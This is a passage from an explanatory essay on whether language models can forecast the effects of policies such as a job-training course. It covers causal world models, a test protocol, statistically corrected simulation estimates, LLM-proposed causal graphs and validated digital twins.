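Conversely, a forecaster may correctly reason that graduates will compete for the same vacancies but badly misjudge how many vacancies there are. Leban and colleagues found both patterns in their questions about interventions. GPT-5.5 recognised 85% of the cases in which the data didn't identify the effect, compared with 30% for GLM 5.3, an open-weight model. But when the data did identify the effect, GPT-5.5's typical error was about 15 times as large as GLM 5.3's.

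A model that only averages past studies can mispredict the effects of a policy unlike those studied, while one that had learned the right causal structure could adjust to the difference. A theorem describes when an agent must have learned such a structure.

### What Richens and Everitt proved

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent that makes good decisions under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. An agent here is anything that chooses actions to achieve a goal. They measure its performance by regret, which is how much worse it does on average than the best possible decision-maker:

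δ = E[U | best decisions] − E[U | agent's decisions],

where U is the agent's score. If δ is zero after every change, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct the full causal model of everything that influences the score. If δ is small, they contain enough for an approximate model, with errors that grow in proportion to δ. Weak causal links may be missing.

A betting game shows the idea behind the proof. In the imaginary city, 65% of jobseekers find work if everyone trains. An agent bets on whether a random jobseeker will find work and scores 1 if it is right. Now add a probability p that a hiring freeze leaves everyone out of work. The jobseeker's chance of a job becomes 0.65 × (1 − p), so the best bet switches from "work" to "no work" when

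0.65 × (1 − p) = 0.5, or p ≈ 0.23.

Someone who sees the agent switch at 0.23 can infer the 65%. If no one trains, the agent switches at about 0.09, which implies 55%. The agent's bets therefore show that training adds 10 points, even if the agent never states that figure. If δ can be as large as 0.1, the switch point when everyone trains could imply anything from 59% to 72%, and a 10-point effect would be hard to detect.

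The theorem has demanding conditions:

- The agent must do well under every "local" change to every relevant variable, and under random mixtures of those changes. A local change sets a variable to a new value, or shifts it, without reference to the other variables.
- The best decision must depend on how the environment works. If one choice is always best, an agent can make it without learning anything.
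- The agent's decision must not affect the environment. A forecast usually meets this condition, but setting a tax rate doesn't. Richens and Everitt expect that the result could extend to such decisions.
- The result covers almost all environments, with exceptions for finely balanced ones in which a variable has no effect on the average score.

The agent may be told which change has occurred. This makes its task easier, so the theorem also covers agents that aren't told. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a certain treatment. To judge the patients' risks without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

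No test of language models discussed here meets the first condition. Vivalt asked about each experiment as it was run, and Lee and colleagues compared two settings at a time. *CausalDS* covers many causal systems but doesn't test any one system under every possible change. Richens and Everitt expect that doing well under a smaller set of changes would still require some causal knowledge, though less than a complete model. So the theorem can't show that a language model with a good forecasting record has learned how an economy works, but it does explain why the model's performance after circumstances change is better evidence of this than another hundred forecasts of the ordinary course of events.

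### A worked protocol for the training course

The city's course makes a convenient test because simple arithmetic gives the right answers. The base prompt contains the employment figures for trained and untrained people in each motivation group. It also includes the information that the city recorded motivation before the course and that nothing besides motivation influences both enrolment and employment. The model then has to work out how much higher employment would be if the city trained everyone instead of no one.

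| Prompt | Answer that follows from the facts | Possible storyteller's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Base prompt | 10 points | 28 points, the raw gap |
| 2. The same figures, but the city recorded motivation after the course, which had raised it, and nothing influences both enrolment and employment | 28 points | 10 points |
| 3. Base prompt with "motivated" changed to "owns a car", plus the colour of the classroom | 10 points | A different number |
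| 4. Prompt 2, followed by an instruction to restore the original facts | 10 points | 28 points |
| 5. Base prompt, plus a consultant's claim that the figures show a 10-point fall, and a request to explain it | The figures contradict the claim | Trainees were too busy to look for work |
| 6. Total employment among trained and untrained people only, with nothing about motivation or other causes | Not identified; anywhere from −36 to +64 points | 28 points |

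Prompt 2 is the hardest to pass by habit, because the numbers are identical in both causal stories and the model has to use the story to choose the calculation. If motivation comes before the course, it is a confounder and the analyst has to adjust for it. If the course raises motivation, adjusting for it would remove some of the course's benefit from the estimate.

Testers should start a new conversation for every run, so that the model can't copy an earlier answer, and run each prompt at least ten times. Even ten correct answers out of ten are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26%. Testers should score the answers before reading the reasoning. For prompt 5, they should also ask the model to explain the true 10-point rise, and have someone who hasn't seen the figures rate how convincing the two explanations are.

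The pattern of failures shows which steps a person should handle. If the model answers 10 to both of the first two prompts, it probably adjusts for any variable it is given, so an analyst should decide what to adjust for. If it fails only prompt 6, it may be safe to use for calculations once someone has checked that the effect is identified. A model that passes all six has applied the stated facts correctly, but the city still has to find out whether motivation is the only confounder.

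## Correcting simulated effects with human data

Suppose the city tests its course on a few hundred jobseekers and has a language model predict how thousands more would fare. The city can use these predictions to adjust the trial's result. The estimate then stays centred on the true effect, however biased the model is, and usually becomes a little more precise. If the city instead treated the predictions as real outcomes, the model's errors would carry over into its estimate.

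### Accurate predictions, wrong effects

As the carbon tax example showed, a simulated effect is wrong when the model's errors differ between conditions, and high accuracy doesn't prevent this. The city's true employment rates are 65% and 55% in the two arms, so the true effect is 10 points. If a model correctly predicts the outcomes of 90% of jobseekers in each arm, each simulated rate could be off by up to 10 points in either direction, and the simulated effect could be anything from −10 to +30 points. Evenly spread errors also shrink the effect. If the model misclassifies one in ten of the people who find work and one in ten of those who don't, in both arms, the simulated rates are 62% and 54%, and the effect is 8 points.

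*This human study did not involve human subjects* cites a test of this problem by Naoki Egami and co-authors. Predicted labels that were 90% accurate gave a regression estimate that was off by about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

The paper distinguishes two ways of dealing with such errors. In one, heuristic validation, researchers show that simulated and human answers agree in one setting, then rely on the simulation alone in a similar one. Some of these checks are hard to fail. One team was encouraged that a GPT model's demand curve sloped down, as economic theory predicts, but also that it did not slope down everywhere, since this might reveal something new about consumers. Other checks test whether a model reproduces the effects found in people, but not whether it also produces effects that were not found in people. In a replication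 of 156 psychology and management studies, language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people.

Using simulated answers without correction is safe only if the training text contains none of the scenarios under study and the model's errors cancel in the estimate. According to the paper, a researcher who could be sure that the errors cancel would no longer need the simulation.

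The alternative is statistical calibration, which uses human answers to the same question in the estimate itself. It doesn't require an accurate model. Heuristic checks are still useful in exploratory work, according to the paper, such as for choosing which of many designs to try on people first.

### The corrected estimator

The correction starts with the average outcome among the people observed and adds a weighted difference between two averages of the model's predictions:

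θ̂ = Ȳ + λ(F̄ − f̄).

Ȳ is the human average, f̄ is the model's average prediction for the same people, F̄ is its average prediction for a much larger sample, and λ is the weight. To estimate a treatment effect, the analyst calculates this estimate for each arm and takes the difference.

Suppose the region around the city has 50,000 jobseekers, with the same true employment rates as the city. The region picks 400 of them at random and trains 200 of those, chosen by lottery. A model uses the region's files to predict every jobseeker's chance of finding work with and without the course.

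| | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Found work, among the 200 in each arm | 62% | 57% |
| Average prediction for those 200 | 71.5% | 60.5% |
| Average prediction for all 50,000 | 74% | 58% |
| Correction with a weight of 0.8 | +2 points | −2 points |
| Corrected rate | 64% | 55% |

The trial alone gives an effect of 5 points and the simulation alone gives 16. The corrected estimate is 9, close to the true 10. The model overestimates employment among trained people by 9 points, but this error cancels because it is in both of its averages. The correction then adjusts only for chance differences in who was drawn. The 200 people who got the course had slightly worse prospects than jobseekers in general, and the 200 who didn't had slightly better ones. In another draw, the correction could move the estimate away from the truth, but it helps on average if the weight is well chosen.

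The estimate stays centred on the truth because the people in each arm are a random sample of the 50,000. Over repeated draws, the average prediction for the sample equals the average prediction for everyone:

E[θ̂] = E[Y] + λ(E[f] − E[f]) = E[Y].

None of this requires accurate predictions. But the weight must not depend on the outcomes in the trial, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes for the same formula, and the model must not have trained on them. *Design-Based Inference with AI Predictions* (Chernozhukov, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example. If a model has learned the participants' outcomes and reproduces every one, Ȳ equals f̄, so with a weight of 1 the estimate is F̄, the model's own average, with no correction.

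Analysts usually want to choose the weight from the data. One way to do this is cross-fitting, which splits the participants into, say, ten groups and sets each group's weight using only data from the other nine.

### How many people the predictions are worth

With unlimited predictions, the variance of the corrected average is

Var(θ̂) = (σ_Y² + λ²σ_f² − 2λρσ_Yσ_f) / n,

where n is the number of people observed, σ_Y and σ_f are the SDs of outcomes and predictions, and ρ is the correlation between them. The variance is smallest when λ = ρσ_Y/σ_f, which is the slope of a line fitted to outcomes and predictions. Substituting this weight gives

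Var(θ̂) = (1 − ρ²)σ_Y² / n.

The human average alone has a variance of σ_Y²/n, so an estimate from n people with predictions is as precise as one from n/(1 − ρ²) people without them. The next table shows this equivalent sample size for 1,000 people at different correlations. The last column assumes that predictions vary as much as outcomes.

| Correlation ρ | Variance left with the best weight | 1,000 people are worth | Worth with a weight of 1 |
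|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1,000 | 500 |
| 0.2 | 96% | 1,042 | 625 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 1,333 | 1,000 |
| 0.8 | 36% | 2,778 | 2,500 |

The method, known as prediction-powered inference, originally used a weight of 1, which makes the estimate worse when the predictions are poor. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) introduced the adjustable weight in *PPI++* to prevent this. If the predictions are useless, the best weight is zero and the formula returns the human average.

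Even a fairly good correlation narrows the confidence interval around the effect only modestly. In the region's trial, a ρ of 0.5 would reduce it from about ±9.6 points to ±8.3.

Each added prediction helps less than the one before. With n real people and N further people simulated, the variance falls by a fraction ρ² × N/(N + n), which approaches ρ² as N grows. For 1,000 real people and a ρ of 0.5, another 1,000 predictions make the sample as precise as one of 1,143 real people, 10,000 make it as precise as one of 1,294, and the limit is 1,333.

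The correlation that matters here is across individual people in the same arm, whereas GPT-4's 0.85 on survey experiments compares effects across studies. A model that gives everyone in an arm the same prediction adds nothing, even if it forecasts the average effect perfectly, because F̄ then equals f̄ and the correction is zero. Direct forecasts, which have the best record, are therefore no use in this formula. The digital twins built from 500 survey answers had an average correlation of 0.197 with their human counterparts, which would make a sample of 1,000 people about as informative as one of 1,040.

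### Gains in real experiments

The idea of combining human subjects and predictions in one study comes from *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025). The paper treats human subjects as the gold standard and predictions as "potentially informative observations". It also provides a power analysis to calculate how to divide a budget between people, who are informative but expensive, and predictions, which are cheap but less informative.

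When they combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones, the result was worth at most 11,275 human decisions. This gain of about 13% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35 by the formula above. *This human study did not involve human subjects* attributes such modest gains partly to the models and partly to people, who often answer the same question differently on different occasions, a variation that no model can predict.

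In a randomised experiment, researchers can observe outcomes for some participants and use a language model to predict them for all. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) derives a family of estimators for this design that are unbiased for the average treatment effect even in small samples. Their software, *mixedsubjects* (2026), offers seven estimators, including the plain difference between arms. According to *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package*, some use one weight for the whole experiment and others use one per arm, which should help if the model predicts treated people better than untreated ones. Some also need two predictions for each person, presumably one with the treatment and one without.

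Predictions can help even when the researcher has measured everyone's outcome, because one arm may by chance contain people with better prospects. Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments*, recommend adding the prediction to an ordinary regression, as one would add age or income. They tried this on the organ donation and green energy experiments from the digital twin study, with 600 people in each and new predictions from GPT-5.4.

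| | Organ donation | Green energy |
|---|---|---|
| Effect among people | +4 points | +25 points |
| Effect if predictions fill in each person's missing outcome | −28 points | −20 points |
| Correlation between prediction and outcome | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Change in variance with a weight of 1 | +36% | +8% |
| Change in variance with the regression | −2% | −14% |

Without a correction, an estimate can get the sign of a large effect wrong. This happens in the second row, which uses each person's real answer in one condition and the model's prediction in the other. The regression barely changes either human estimate, but it makes the green energy estimate noticeably more precise.

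Ordinary data can reduce the variance of an estimated effect more than a language model's predictions can. In a test of a new search ranking on an online platform, Arbour and colleagues reduced the variance by 1.3% with predictions, 15.5% with users' past behaviour and 16.4% with both. For an evaluation of a jobs programme, participants' employment records would probably be a better starting point than a model's predictions.

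Chernozhukov and colleagues ran the most policy-relevant test, using a trial of cash payments in Illinois and Texas. The trial paid 1,000 low-income adults $1,000 a month for three years and another 2,000 adults $50 a month. Given each person's answers to an initial survey, Claude Opus 4.6 predicted outcomes such as spending and savings under both payments. The researchers then treated the real outcomes as known for only 10% of each group, and repeated the analysis with 500 random draws.

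Across 14 outcomes, the correction reduced the variance by an average of 19.6% with a weight of 1 and 21.0% with a tuned weight. The best method, which also used the survey answers, worked examples and features extracted by the model, reduced it by 27.6%. With that reduction, an estimate from 300 known outcomes is about as precise as an uncorrected estimate from 414. The method's 95% intervals contained the full trial's result 94.7% of the time.

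These gains may be larger than they would be in a new trial. The 14 outcomes all had clear effects in the full trial, and Claude was trained after the results became public. Knowing which kinds of people had responded most could have helped Claude, though knowing the published averages would not have, because anything added equally to every prediction in an arm cancels out.

### Fine-tuning on past experiments

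Human data can also improve the model before anyone uses it. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) assembled SocSci210, a collection of 2.9 million responses from 400,491 people in 210 survey experiments on US samples. They trained small open models on 170 of the experiments to predict a person's answer from demographic details, the experimental condition and the question, then tested them on the other 40.

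The main score is the Wasserstein distance. It is the average distance that simulated answers would have to move along the scale to match the human distribution, divided by the scale's length. Accuracy is again 1 minus the average gap between predicted and real answers, here given as a percentage.

| | Distance (lower is better) | Individual accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers spread evenly over the scale | 0.203 | 61.2 |
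| GPT-4o | 0.174 | 72.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, untrained on SocSci210 | 0.205 | 72.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained on people's answers | 0.151 | 69.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained on contrasting pairs | 0.181 | 74.0 |
| Human answers, resampled | 0.125 | – |

Before training, Qwen's answers were no closer to the human distribution than an even spread of answers would be. Training on people's answers closed about two thirds of the gap to resampled human data, but made the model's predictions of individuals' answers worse. Kolluri and colleagues explain that a model can match a distribution by giving varied answers, but these miss an individual's answer more often than a guess near the middle does.

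The most realistic version could therefore be the wrong choice for the corrected estimator. A model that drew every answer at random from exactly the right distribution would have a distance of zero and a correlation of zero, so it would add no precision. Averaging many answers for each person avoids part of the problem. For yes-or-no outcomes, Arbour and colleagues recommend either doing this or using the probability that the model assigns to "yes".

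Fine-tuning helped most when the training data included other conditions from the same experiments. After training on three quarters of the conditions, Llama 3 8B reduced its distance on the rest by 71%, from 0.219 to 0.063, which is better than the 0.090 for resampled human data. On new outcome questions, the reduction was 49%. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned how changes in the conditions affect answers. Another possible explanation is that the conditions barely changed people's answers, in which case a model could score well while ignoring them, as with the noodle promotions.

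Measuring the treatment effects would help to settle this, but the main results cover only distributions and individual answers. The simulated and human averages can't differ by more than the distance between their distributions. With a distance of 0.063 in both conditions, the estimated effect could still be wrong by up to 0.126 of the scale, or about three quarters of a point on a scale from 1 to 7. Many survey treatments have smaller effects than that. The earlier comparison with regressions did measure effects, and fine-tuned models did better in only one of 72 tries.

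### When there is no trial to correct with

The correction requires outcomes from people who have experienced the exact policy in question. Those people must be a random sample of the population the model simulates, or the analyst has to reweight them. The jobseekers who volunteered for the city's course would not be a random sample.

Some researchers who meet these requirements may not need the model. *This human study did not involve human subjects* asks whether someone with enough human data to estimate the model's errors reliably would be equally satisfied with the human data alone. The case for adding the model's predictions is strongest where each participant is expensive and precision matters a great deal, as in health.

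An untried policy has no treated group, so the analyst can correct only the simulated outcomes without the policy, which can make the estimated effect less accurate. In the carbon tax example, simulation A overstated support by 8 points both with and without the leaflet, so its estimated effect of 4 points was right. Correcting only the group without the leaflet would lower that group's average from 58 to 50 and raise the estimated effect to 12. Borrowing a correction from an earlier policy avoids this problem only if the model makes the same errors about both policies, and the analyst needs to know how the two policies work to have a reason to expect that.

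## Building an explicit causal model with a language model

An analyst without a trial needs an account of how the policy works, and a language model can help write one. The analyst can divide the work so that the model's text is never used as the estimate. The language model lists the relevant variables and proposes which ones influence which. People check the proposal against records and their knowledge of the place. A program then tests whether the effect is identified, an estimator computes it from data, and the language model reports the result and the assumptions behind it. Each step can fail, and different people can catch the errors at different steps.

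Suppose the city never ran its lottery and has only its files on 1,000 jobseekers. The councillor asks again how the course affects employment.

### Proposing variables and links

A language model can quickly list things that might influence both enrolment and employment, such as motivation, health, childcare and past earnings. This is useful because an analyst can't adjust for a confounder that nobody thought of. The model then turns the list into a graph, in which an arrow from one variable to another stands for a direct influence. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim than including one, because it sets the influence to exactly zero, while an arrow allows an influence of any size. Ten variables form 45 pairs and allow about 4 × 10¹⁸ different graphs without loops, so the model's choice of graph needs some justification.

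A causal graph that a language model has invented is ungrounded until someone checks it. One arrow may rest on a dozen trials and another on what usually sounds right, but they look the same in the graph. Drawing the same graph ten times shows only that the model is consistent. Local facts are especially easy to miss. If the job centre offers the course only after three months out of work, time out of work influences enrolment and probably employment too. A caseworker would see at once if those arrows were missing, but a language model could not if nobody had told it about the rule.

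Models drew links well when Yang and colleagues told them each variable's role, but the city's analyst has to work out the roles.

*InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on a task close to this one. The models were given the setting, policy and aim of each of 744 published studies of real policies, but no causal graph. They had to propose a research design, including the method, the treatment, the outcome, the comparison groups and the variables to control for. A grader compared each proposal with the published design and scored it from 0 to 1. The main results cover only the 74 studies published in 2025, to limit contamination. Here are the scores of three of the twelve models, alone and as part of STRIDES, a system that divides the work among several agents.

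| | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, alone | 0.578 | 0.539 | 0.497 |
| Overall, with STRIDES | 0.665 | 0.652 | 0.621 |
| Choice of method, alone | 0.493 | 0.541 | 0.477 |
| Choice of method, with STRIDES | 0.515 | 0.634 | 0.646 |
| Control variables, alone | 0.652 | 0.488 | 0.508 |
| Control variables, with STRIDES | 0.842 | 0.550 | 0.500 |

GPT-5.1 had the best overall score of the twelve models working alone, none of which is current. But 42 of the 74 studies used difference-in-differences, so a program that always named that method would have matched the published choice 57% of the time, more often than any of the models did alone. The comparison is rough, because the grading allows partial credit. A low score also doesn't prove that a design is bad, since several designs are often valid for the same policy and the researchers published only one.

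STRIDES has seven agents. One drafts a theory of how the policy works, and another chooses a method. Two more look for measurable indicators and invent a dataset with plausible effects. A coding agent runs the analysis on the invented data, a critic sends flawed designs back, and a last agent writes up the result. The critic seems useful, since it accounted for 0.102 of Claude Sonnet 4's gain of 0.113.

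Running the code on invented data can show that the code works, but not what the policy does. The critic is also instructed to send a design back if the results contradict the theory, for instance because an estimate has the wrong sign. This does little harm with invented data but is risky with real data. A critic using an ordinary theory of deterrence would send back a design that found that a fine made parents collect their children later.

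### Checking the graph

Records can rule out some graphs. Suppose the language model draws an arrow from motivation to training and another from training to employment, but none directly from motivation to employment. If this graph were right, then among people who trained, the motivated would find work at the same rate as the others. In the city's files the rates are 80% and 50%, so the graph is wrong.

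The correct graph has an arrow between every pair of these three variables, so it is compatible with any set of figures. The city's files therefore can't confirm or refute it, and they can't show which way an arrow points. Dates often can show the direction, if someone knows when the city recorded motivation.

An unmeasured confounder is the hardest error to detect from records, though a placebo test on earnings from before the course sometimes reveals one.

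Simulators raise the same difficulty. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2026) considers simulators that predict how a real process will respond to an intervention, and treats checking them against real data as a problem in causal inference. This is because a correct prediction can look wrong beside the data. In the city's example, a correct prediction of 65% employment if everyone trained would look 9 points too low beside the 74% of actual trainees who found work.

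### When an adjustment hides the effect

Once people have accepted a graph, a program can work out which variables to adjust for. The usual rule is Pearl's back-door criterion. A set of variables is enough if none of them is a consequence of the treatment and together they block every path between the treatment and the outcome that starts with an arrow into the treatment. In the city example, motivation creates such a path because it has arrows to both training and employment. Comparing people with the same motivation blocks the path. If the city never recorded motivation, the program reports that no set of recorded variables is enough.

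The program can't check whether the graph is true, so one wrong or missing arrow can lead it to certify a wrong answer. Suppose the language model correctly includes job interviews as an influence on employment but leaves out the arrow from training to interviews. The program will then allow the analyst to adjust for interviews. The analyst probably will, because adjusting for a variable that predicts the outcome well normally makes an estimate more precise.

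The version of the city that assigned places by lottery shows the damage on its own, because it has no confounding. Each arm has 1,000 people, and we assume the course works only by getting people interviews.

| | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Got an interview | 600 | 400 |
| Found work after an interview | 510 (85%) | 340 (85%) |
| Found work without an interview | 140 (35%) | 210 (35%) |
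| Found work in total | 650 (65%) | 550 (55%) |

The course adds 10 points. But trained and untrained people do equally well among those who had an interview, and also among those who had none. Adjusting for interviews therefore gives an effect of zero, because it holds constant what the course changed.

Adjusting for interviews can even reverse the sign of the estimated effect. Suppose 400 people in each arm are strong candidates who get an interview either way, and 90% of them find work. Another 200 get an interview only if they train, and their chance of work is 85% with the course and 35% without it. The other 400 never get an interview, and 30% of them find work. As before, 650 trained people and 550 untrained people find work. Here, the untrained people who get an interview are all strong candidates, and 90% of them find work. The trained people who get one include weaker candidates,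 so their rate is 88.3%. Among people without an interview, the rates are 31.7% for the untrained and 30% for the trained. The adjusted effect is −1.7 percentage points, although the course lowers nobody's chance of a job.

If places were assigned by lottery, the missing arrow would show up in the city's records, since chance can't explain 600 interviews in one arm and 400 in the other. Otherwise, the gap might come from motivation, and someone would have to point out that the interviews came after the course. A simple precaution is to adjust only for what the city recorded before anyone enrolled. That would have prevented this mistake, but it can still fail in other cases because people may change their behaviour once they know they have a place.

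### Computing the effect

Even with a sound graph, the analyst has to measure the confounders well and model them correctly. The standard warning is Robert LaLonde's 1986 study, which replaced a trial's control group with survey respondents and often produced estimates with the wrong sign. In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba re-analysed the comparison, using a second year of earlier earnings among other changes. Imbens and Xu found that even modern methods generally fail placebo tests on these data.

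For forty years, much of this argument depended on one trial. In *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins*, Chetty, Fogel and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with 37 randomised trials of American training and employment programmes and the tax records of 327 million people. They trained boosted decision trees, a kind of statistical model, to predict what each participant would have earned without the programme, and used no language model in the estimation. Their "digital twins" are predictions from the records of similar people, whereas the twins described earlier were language models prompted with one person's survey answers.

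If m(X) is the predicted income of someone with characteristics X who doesn't take part, the estimate is

effect = average of [Y − m(X)] over participants − average of [Y − m(X)] over similar non-participants.

The second term corrects the trees' errors. If they predict $500 too little for people of this kind, the first term overstates the effect by $500 and the second subtracts that amount. The characteristics cover five years of earnings, industry, age, family and neighbourhood, all from before enrolment. The predictions used no data from the trials' control groups, so the trials were a fair test of them.

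Across the 37 trials, the estimated effects on yearly earnings two to five years after enrolment correlated at 0.93 with the effects measured in the experiments. For Year Up United, which gives disadvantaged young adults a year of classes and an internship, the estimate was $10,116 and the trial's result was $9,627. For a subsidised jobs programme in Los Angeles, the estimate was $1,913 and the result was $2,004.

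Some of the disagreement is chance. The root mean squared gap between the two sets of estimates was $2,333, and Chetty and colleagues remove the noise in the trials' control groups ($1,366) and in their own predictions ($795):

√(2,333² − 1,366² − 795²) ≈ $1,717.

This is the typical bias. Adding back the chance error in their estimates gives a total error of $2,073, slightly less than the $2,126 for the trials, which are unbiased but small. The $2,073 assumes the larger numbers of participants that programmes usually have outside trials. With as many participants as the trials had, the total error is $2,257, slightly more than that of the trials.

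They also ran LaLonde's regression for each of the 37 trials and then improved it one feature at a time.

| Typical bias | LaLonde's characteristics | Fuller characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, survey-sized sample | $4,485 | $3,365 |
| Linear regression, tax records | $3,746 | $2,698 |
| Machine learning, tax records | $3,279 | $1,717 |

No single improvement was enough, and the choice of variables mattered most when the data and the method could make use of them. The machine-learning estimates had a typical bias of $10,603 with demographics alone and $3,822 with work history alone. An analyst reviewing a language model's list of confounders for a training course should therefore look for earlier earnings first.

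The estimates still rest on an assumption that is false. If nothing unrecorded influenced both enrolment and earnings, the remaining differences from the trials would be down to chance, and a statistical test rejects this decisively (p < 0.001). One failure is easy to see. Adults often sign up just after losing a job, which their earlier records can't predict, so the method expects them to earn too much in the year they enrol. That error fades within a year or so. What makes the method usable is that Chetty and colleagues measured how wrong it tends to be, and the $1,717 gives a reader a reason to trust it that no graph could supply. (Raj Chetty leads an organisation that uses these methods to choose training programmes to invest in.)

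Errors also enter through code and data, and a language model can check for them. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, had one re-run the data and code behind 4,452 articles in five leading economics journals. The workflow flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles or their appendices, though that count doesn't show how many conclusions would change. It also tested how fragile the results were, and in 963 of 1,908 articles, removing a single unit from the data changed a reported estimate by more than 100%.

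Here the language model runs, tests and speeds up calculations, while the numbers come from the original data. The workflow also proposed extensions to 923 articles, all within the articles' original assumptions. It would presumably reproduce the interview-adjusted estimate without flagging a problem, because the arithmetic is right, so someone who knows what happens at a job centre has to point out that the adjustment is wrong.

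### Reporting the result

In the last step, the language model summarizes the program's output for a councillor, and it may omit or weaken the conditions the estimate depends on. The easiest mistake is to change the population. The estimates from tax records are effects on people who chose to enrol, so they don't support a claim that every unemployed young adult would gain $10,116 a year. To guard against such mistakes, the program can insert the estimate, its range, the population and the list of assumptions directly into the summary, leaving the language model to write only the explanation around them. Anyone with the program's output can then check the summary against it.

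### What structure adds for an untried policy

The methods so far need people who have been through the programme, and an untried policy has none. One option is to skip the causal model and ask a language model for the counterfactual. *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (Zonghao Yang, 2024) did this for interest rates on online loans, using GPT-3.5. The prompt gave the details of a loan and its borrower, the actual outcome, and another statistical model's prediction for a different interest rate. GPT-3.5 then played four credit experts who discussed what would have happened at that rate. It produced the counterfactual without a causal graph or a separate estimator.

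Of nearly 800,000 loans, 12.3% had ended in default. GPT-3.5 predicted a default rate of 9.7% at the new rates, which were 0.2 points lower on average, and the statistical model predicted 6.2%. Yang suggests that GPT-3.5 was correcting the statistical model's mistake. But nobody observed these loans at the new rates, and GPT-3.5's prediction may be closer to the actual figure only because the prompt included the actual outcome.

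Yang also tested two rules, that a defaulted loan should still default at a higher interest rate and that a repaid loan should still be repaid at a lower one. GPT-3.5 followed the first rule in 85.3% of cases and the second in 99.6%, while the newer GPT-4o followed both every time in a sample of 10,000. These rules are the monotonicity assumption again, and a model can satisfy them while getting the size of every effect wrong. Drawing a causal graph would at least have raised the question of whether riskier borrowers had paid higher rates to begin with.

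Yang also remarks that a new interest rate may change borrowers' behaviour in ways that past loans don't show. This is an example of the Lucas critique. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that patterns in past data partly reflect how people responded to the rules of the time, so the patterns may not hold when the rules change.

Suppose the city offers employers a bonus for hiring anyone who has been out of work for six months. Its records show how many people find jobs in their fifth month out of work, and a forecast based on those records assumes this number will stay the same. But an employer who finds a good candidate in the fifth month can delay hiring them to collect the bonus. If an empty post costs $800 a month, waiting is worthwhile for a $1,000 bonus but not for a $500 one. A causal model that includes the employer's choice can predict this delay before it has ever happened,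 provided the $800 is about right and employers have heard of the bonus.

Structure also helps when a result has to travel. Say the course raises employment by 15 points for motivated people and 5 for others. In the city, where half are motivated, the average is 10. In a town where only a fifth are motivated, it would be

0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 5 = 7 points.

The analyst uses the graph to identify which differences between the two places to correct for. The calculation fails if something else alters the effect, such as the quality of the teaching or the employers nearby. This appears to be common. Using the tax records, Chetty and colleagues estimate that Year Up United's effect two years after enrolment rose from $5,198 for people who joined in 2007 to $12,000 for those who joined in 2017, then fell to $9,077 for the 2022 group. In one city the effect grew from $3,781 to $13,247 between 2007 and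 2022, and in another it stayed at about $6,783.

Even within the 2013–14 trial, the true effect varied between the nine sites with a standard deviation of about $7,000. For a site one standard deviation above the average, the trial's pooled result would be off by about $7,050, compared with a typical error of $2,073 for an estimate from that site's own participants. But that estimate needs the participants' later earnings, so it can't be made for a town that has never had the programme. The typical size of the method's bias can be carried over to a new site, provided people there enrol for much the same reasons as people in the trials did.

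A large programme can also change prices and wages. For example, a region might have 5,000 welders earning $20 an hour and offer a welding course to people who would otherwise earn $16. A trial with 50 trainees finds a gain of about $4 an hour. Training 1,000 people adds 20% to the number of welders. If each extra 1% lowers welders' pay by 0.5%, the wage falls by 10%, to $18. The gain per trainee halves to $2 an hour, and the 5,000 existing welders each lose $2 an hour, while their employers pay less. Comparing trainees with untrained people would not reveal the existing welders' losses. Chetty and colleagues' estimates also leave out these losses, because they make the standard assumption that one person's training doesn't affect another's earnings.

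### Why structure is no guarantee

The welding forecast depends heavily on one number, the percentage by which pay falls for each extra 1% of welders. If pay falls by 1% instead of 0.5%, the wage drops to $16 and the trainees gain nothing. At 0.25%, they gain $3. If the analyst took that number from a study of similar workers, a critic can look up the study. If a language model supplied a plausible-sounding number, the forecast is still a simulation, with some arithmetic added. The same is true of the $800 in the hiring example.

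A method that works in one field can also fail in the next. Chetty and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which similar machine-learning methods were badly biased for Facebook adverts. Facebook chose who saw each advert partly using bidding information that the researchers didn't have. Chetty and colleagues also cite a 2025 study of trials in developing countries, where the bias was large compared with the differences between programmes. The datasets in those cases were usually small. The methods relied on much the same formal assumption each time, but only comparison with trials could have revealed that it came much closer to holding for American training programmes with long earnings histories.

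Sceptics can also point out that GPT-6 Astra predicted the results of new experiments fairly accurately without being given a causal graph. Its typical error is known, at least for that kind of experiment, whereas a graph drawn for a single policy has no track record. When the two disagree about a modest programme like those in past trials, the forecast may well deserve more weight. The graph deserves more weight when the disagreement comes from an effect that a small trial couldn't produce, such as a fall in wages, and the analyst has data on its likely size.

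None of these studies has tested how good language models' causal graphs are, though it should be possible. *InterveneBench* scores designs without estimating real effects, Yang used no graph, Schwartz and his co-authors re-ran other people's designs, and Chetty's team used no language model. The 37 training trials would make a good test. A language model could choose the variables to adjust for in each programme, given only the programme's description and the available records. Comparing the resulting estimates with the trial results would show how much bias remained.

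## What can go wrong when a simulated effect guides a decision

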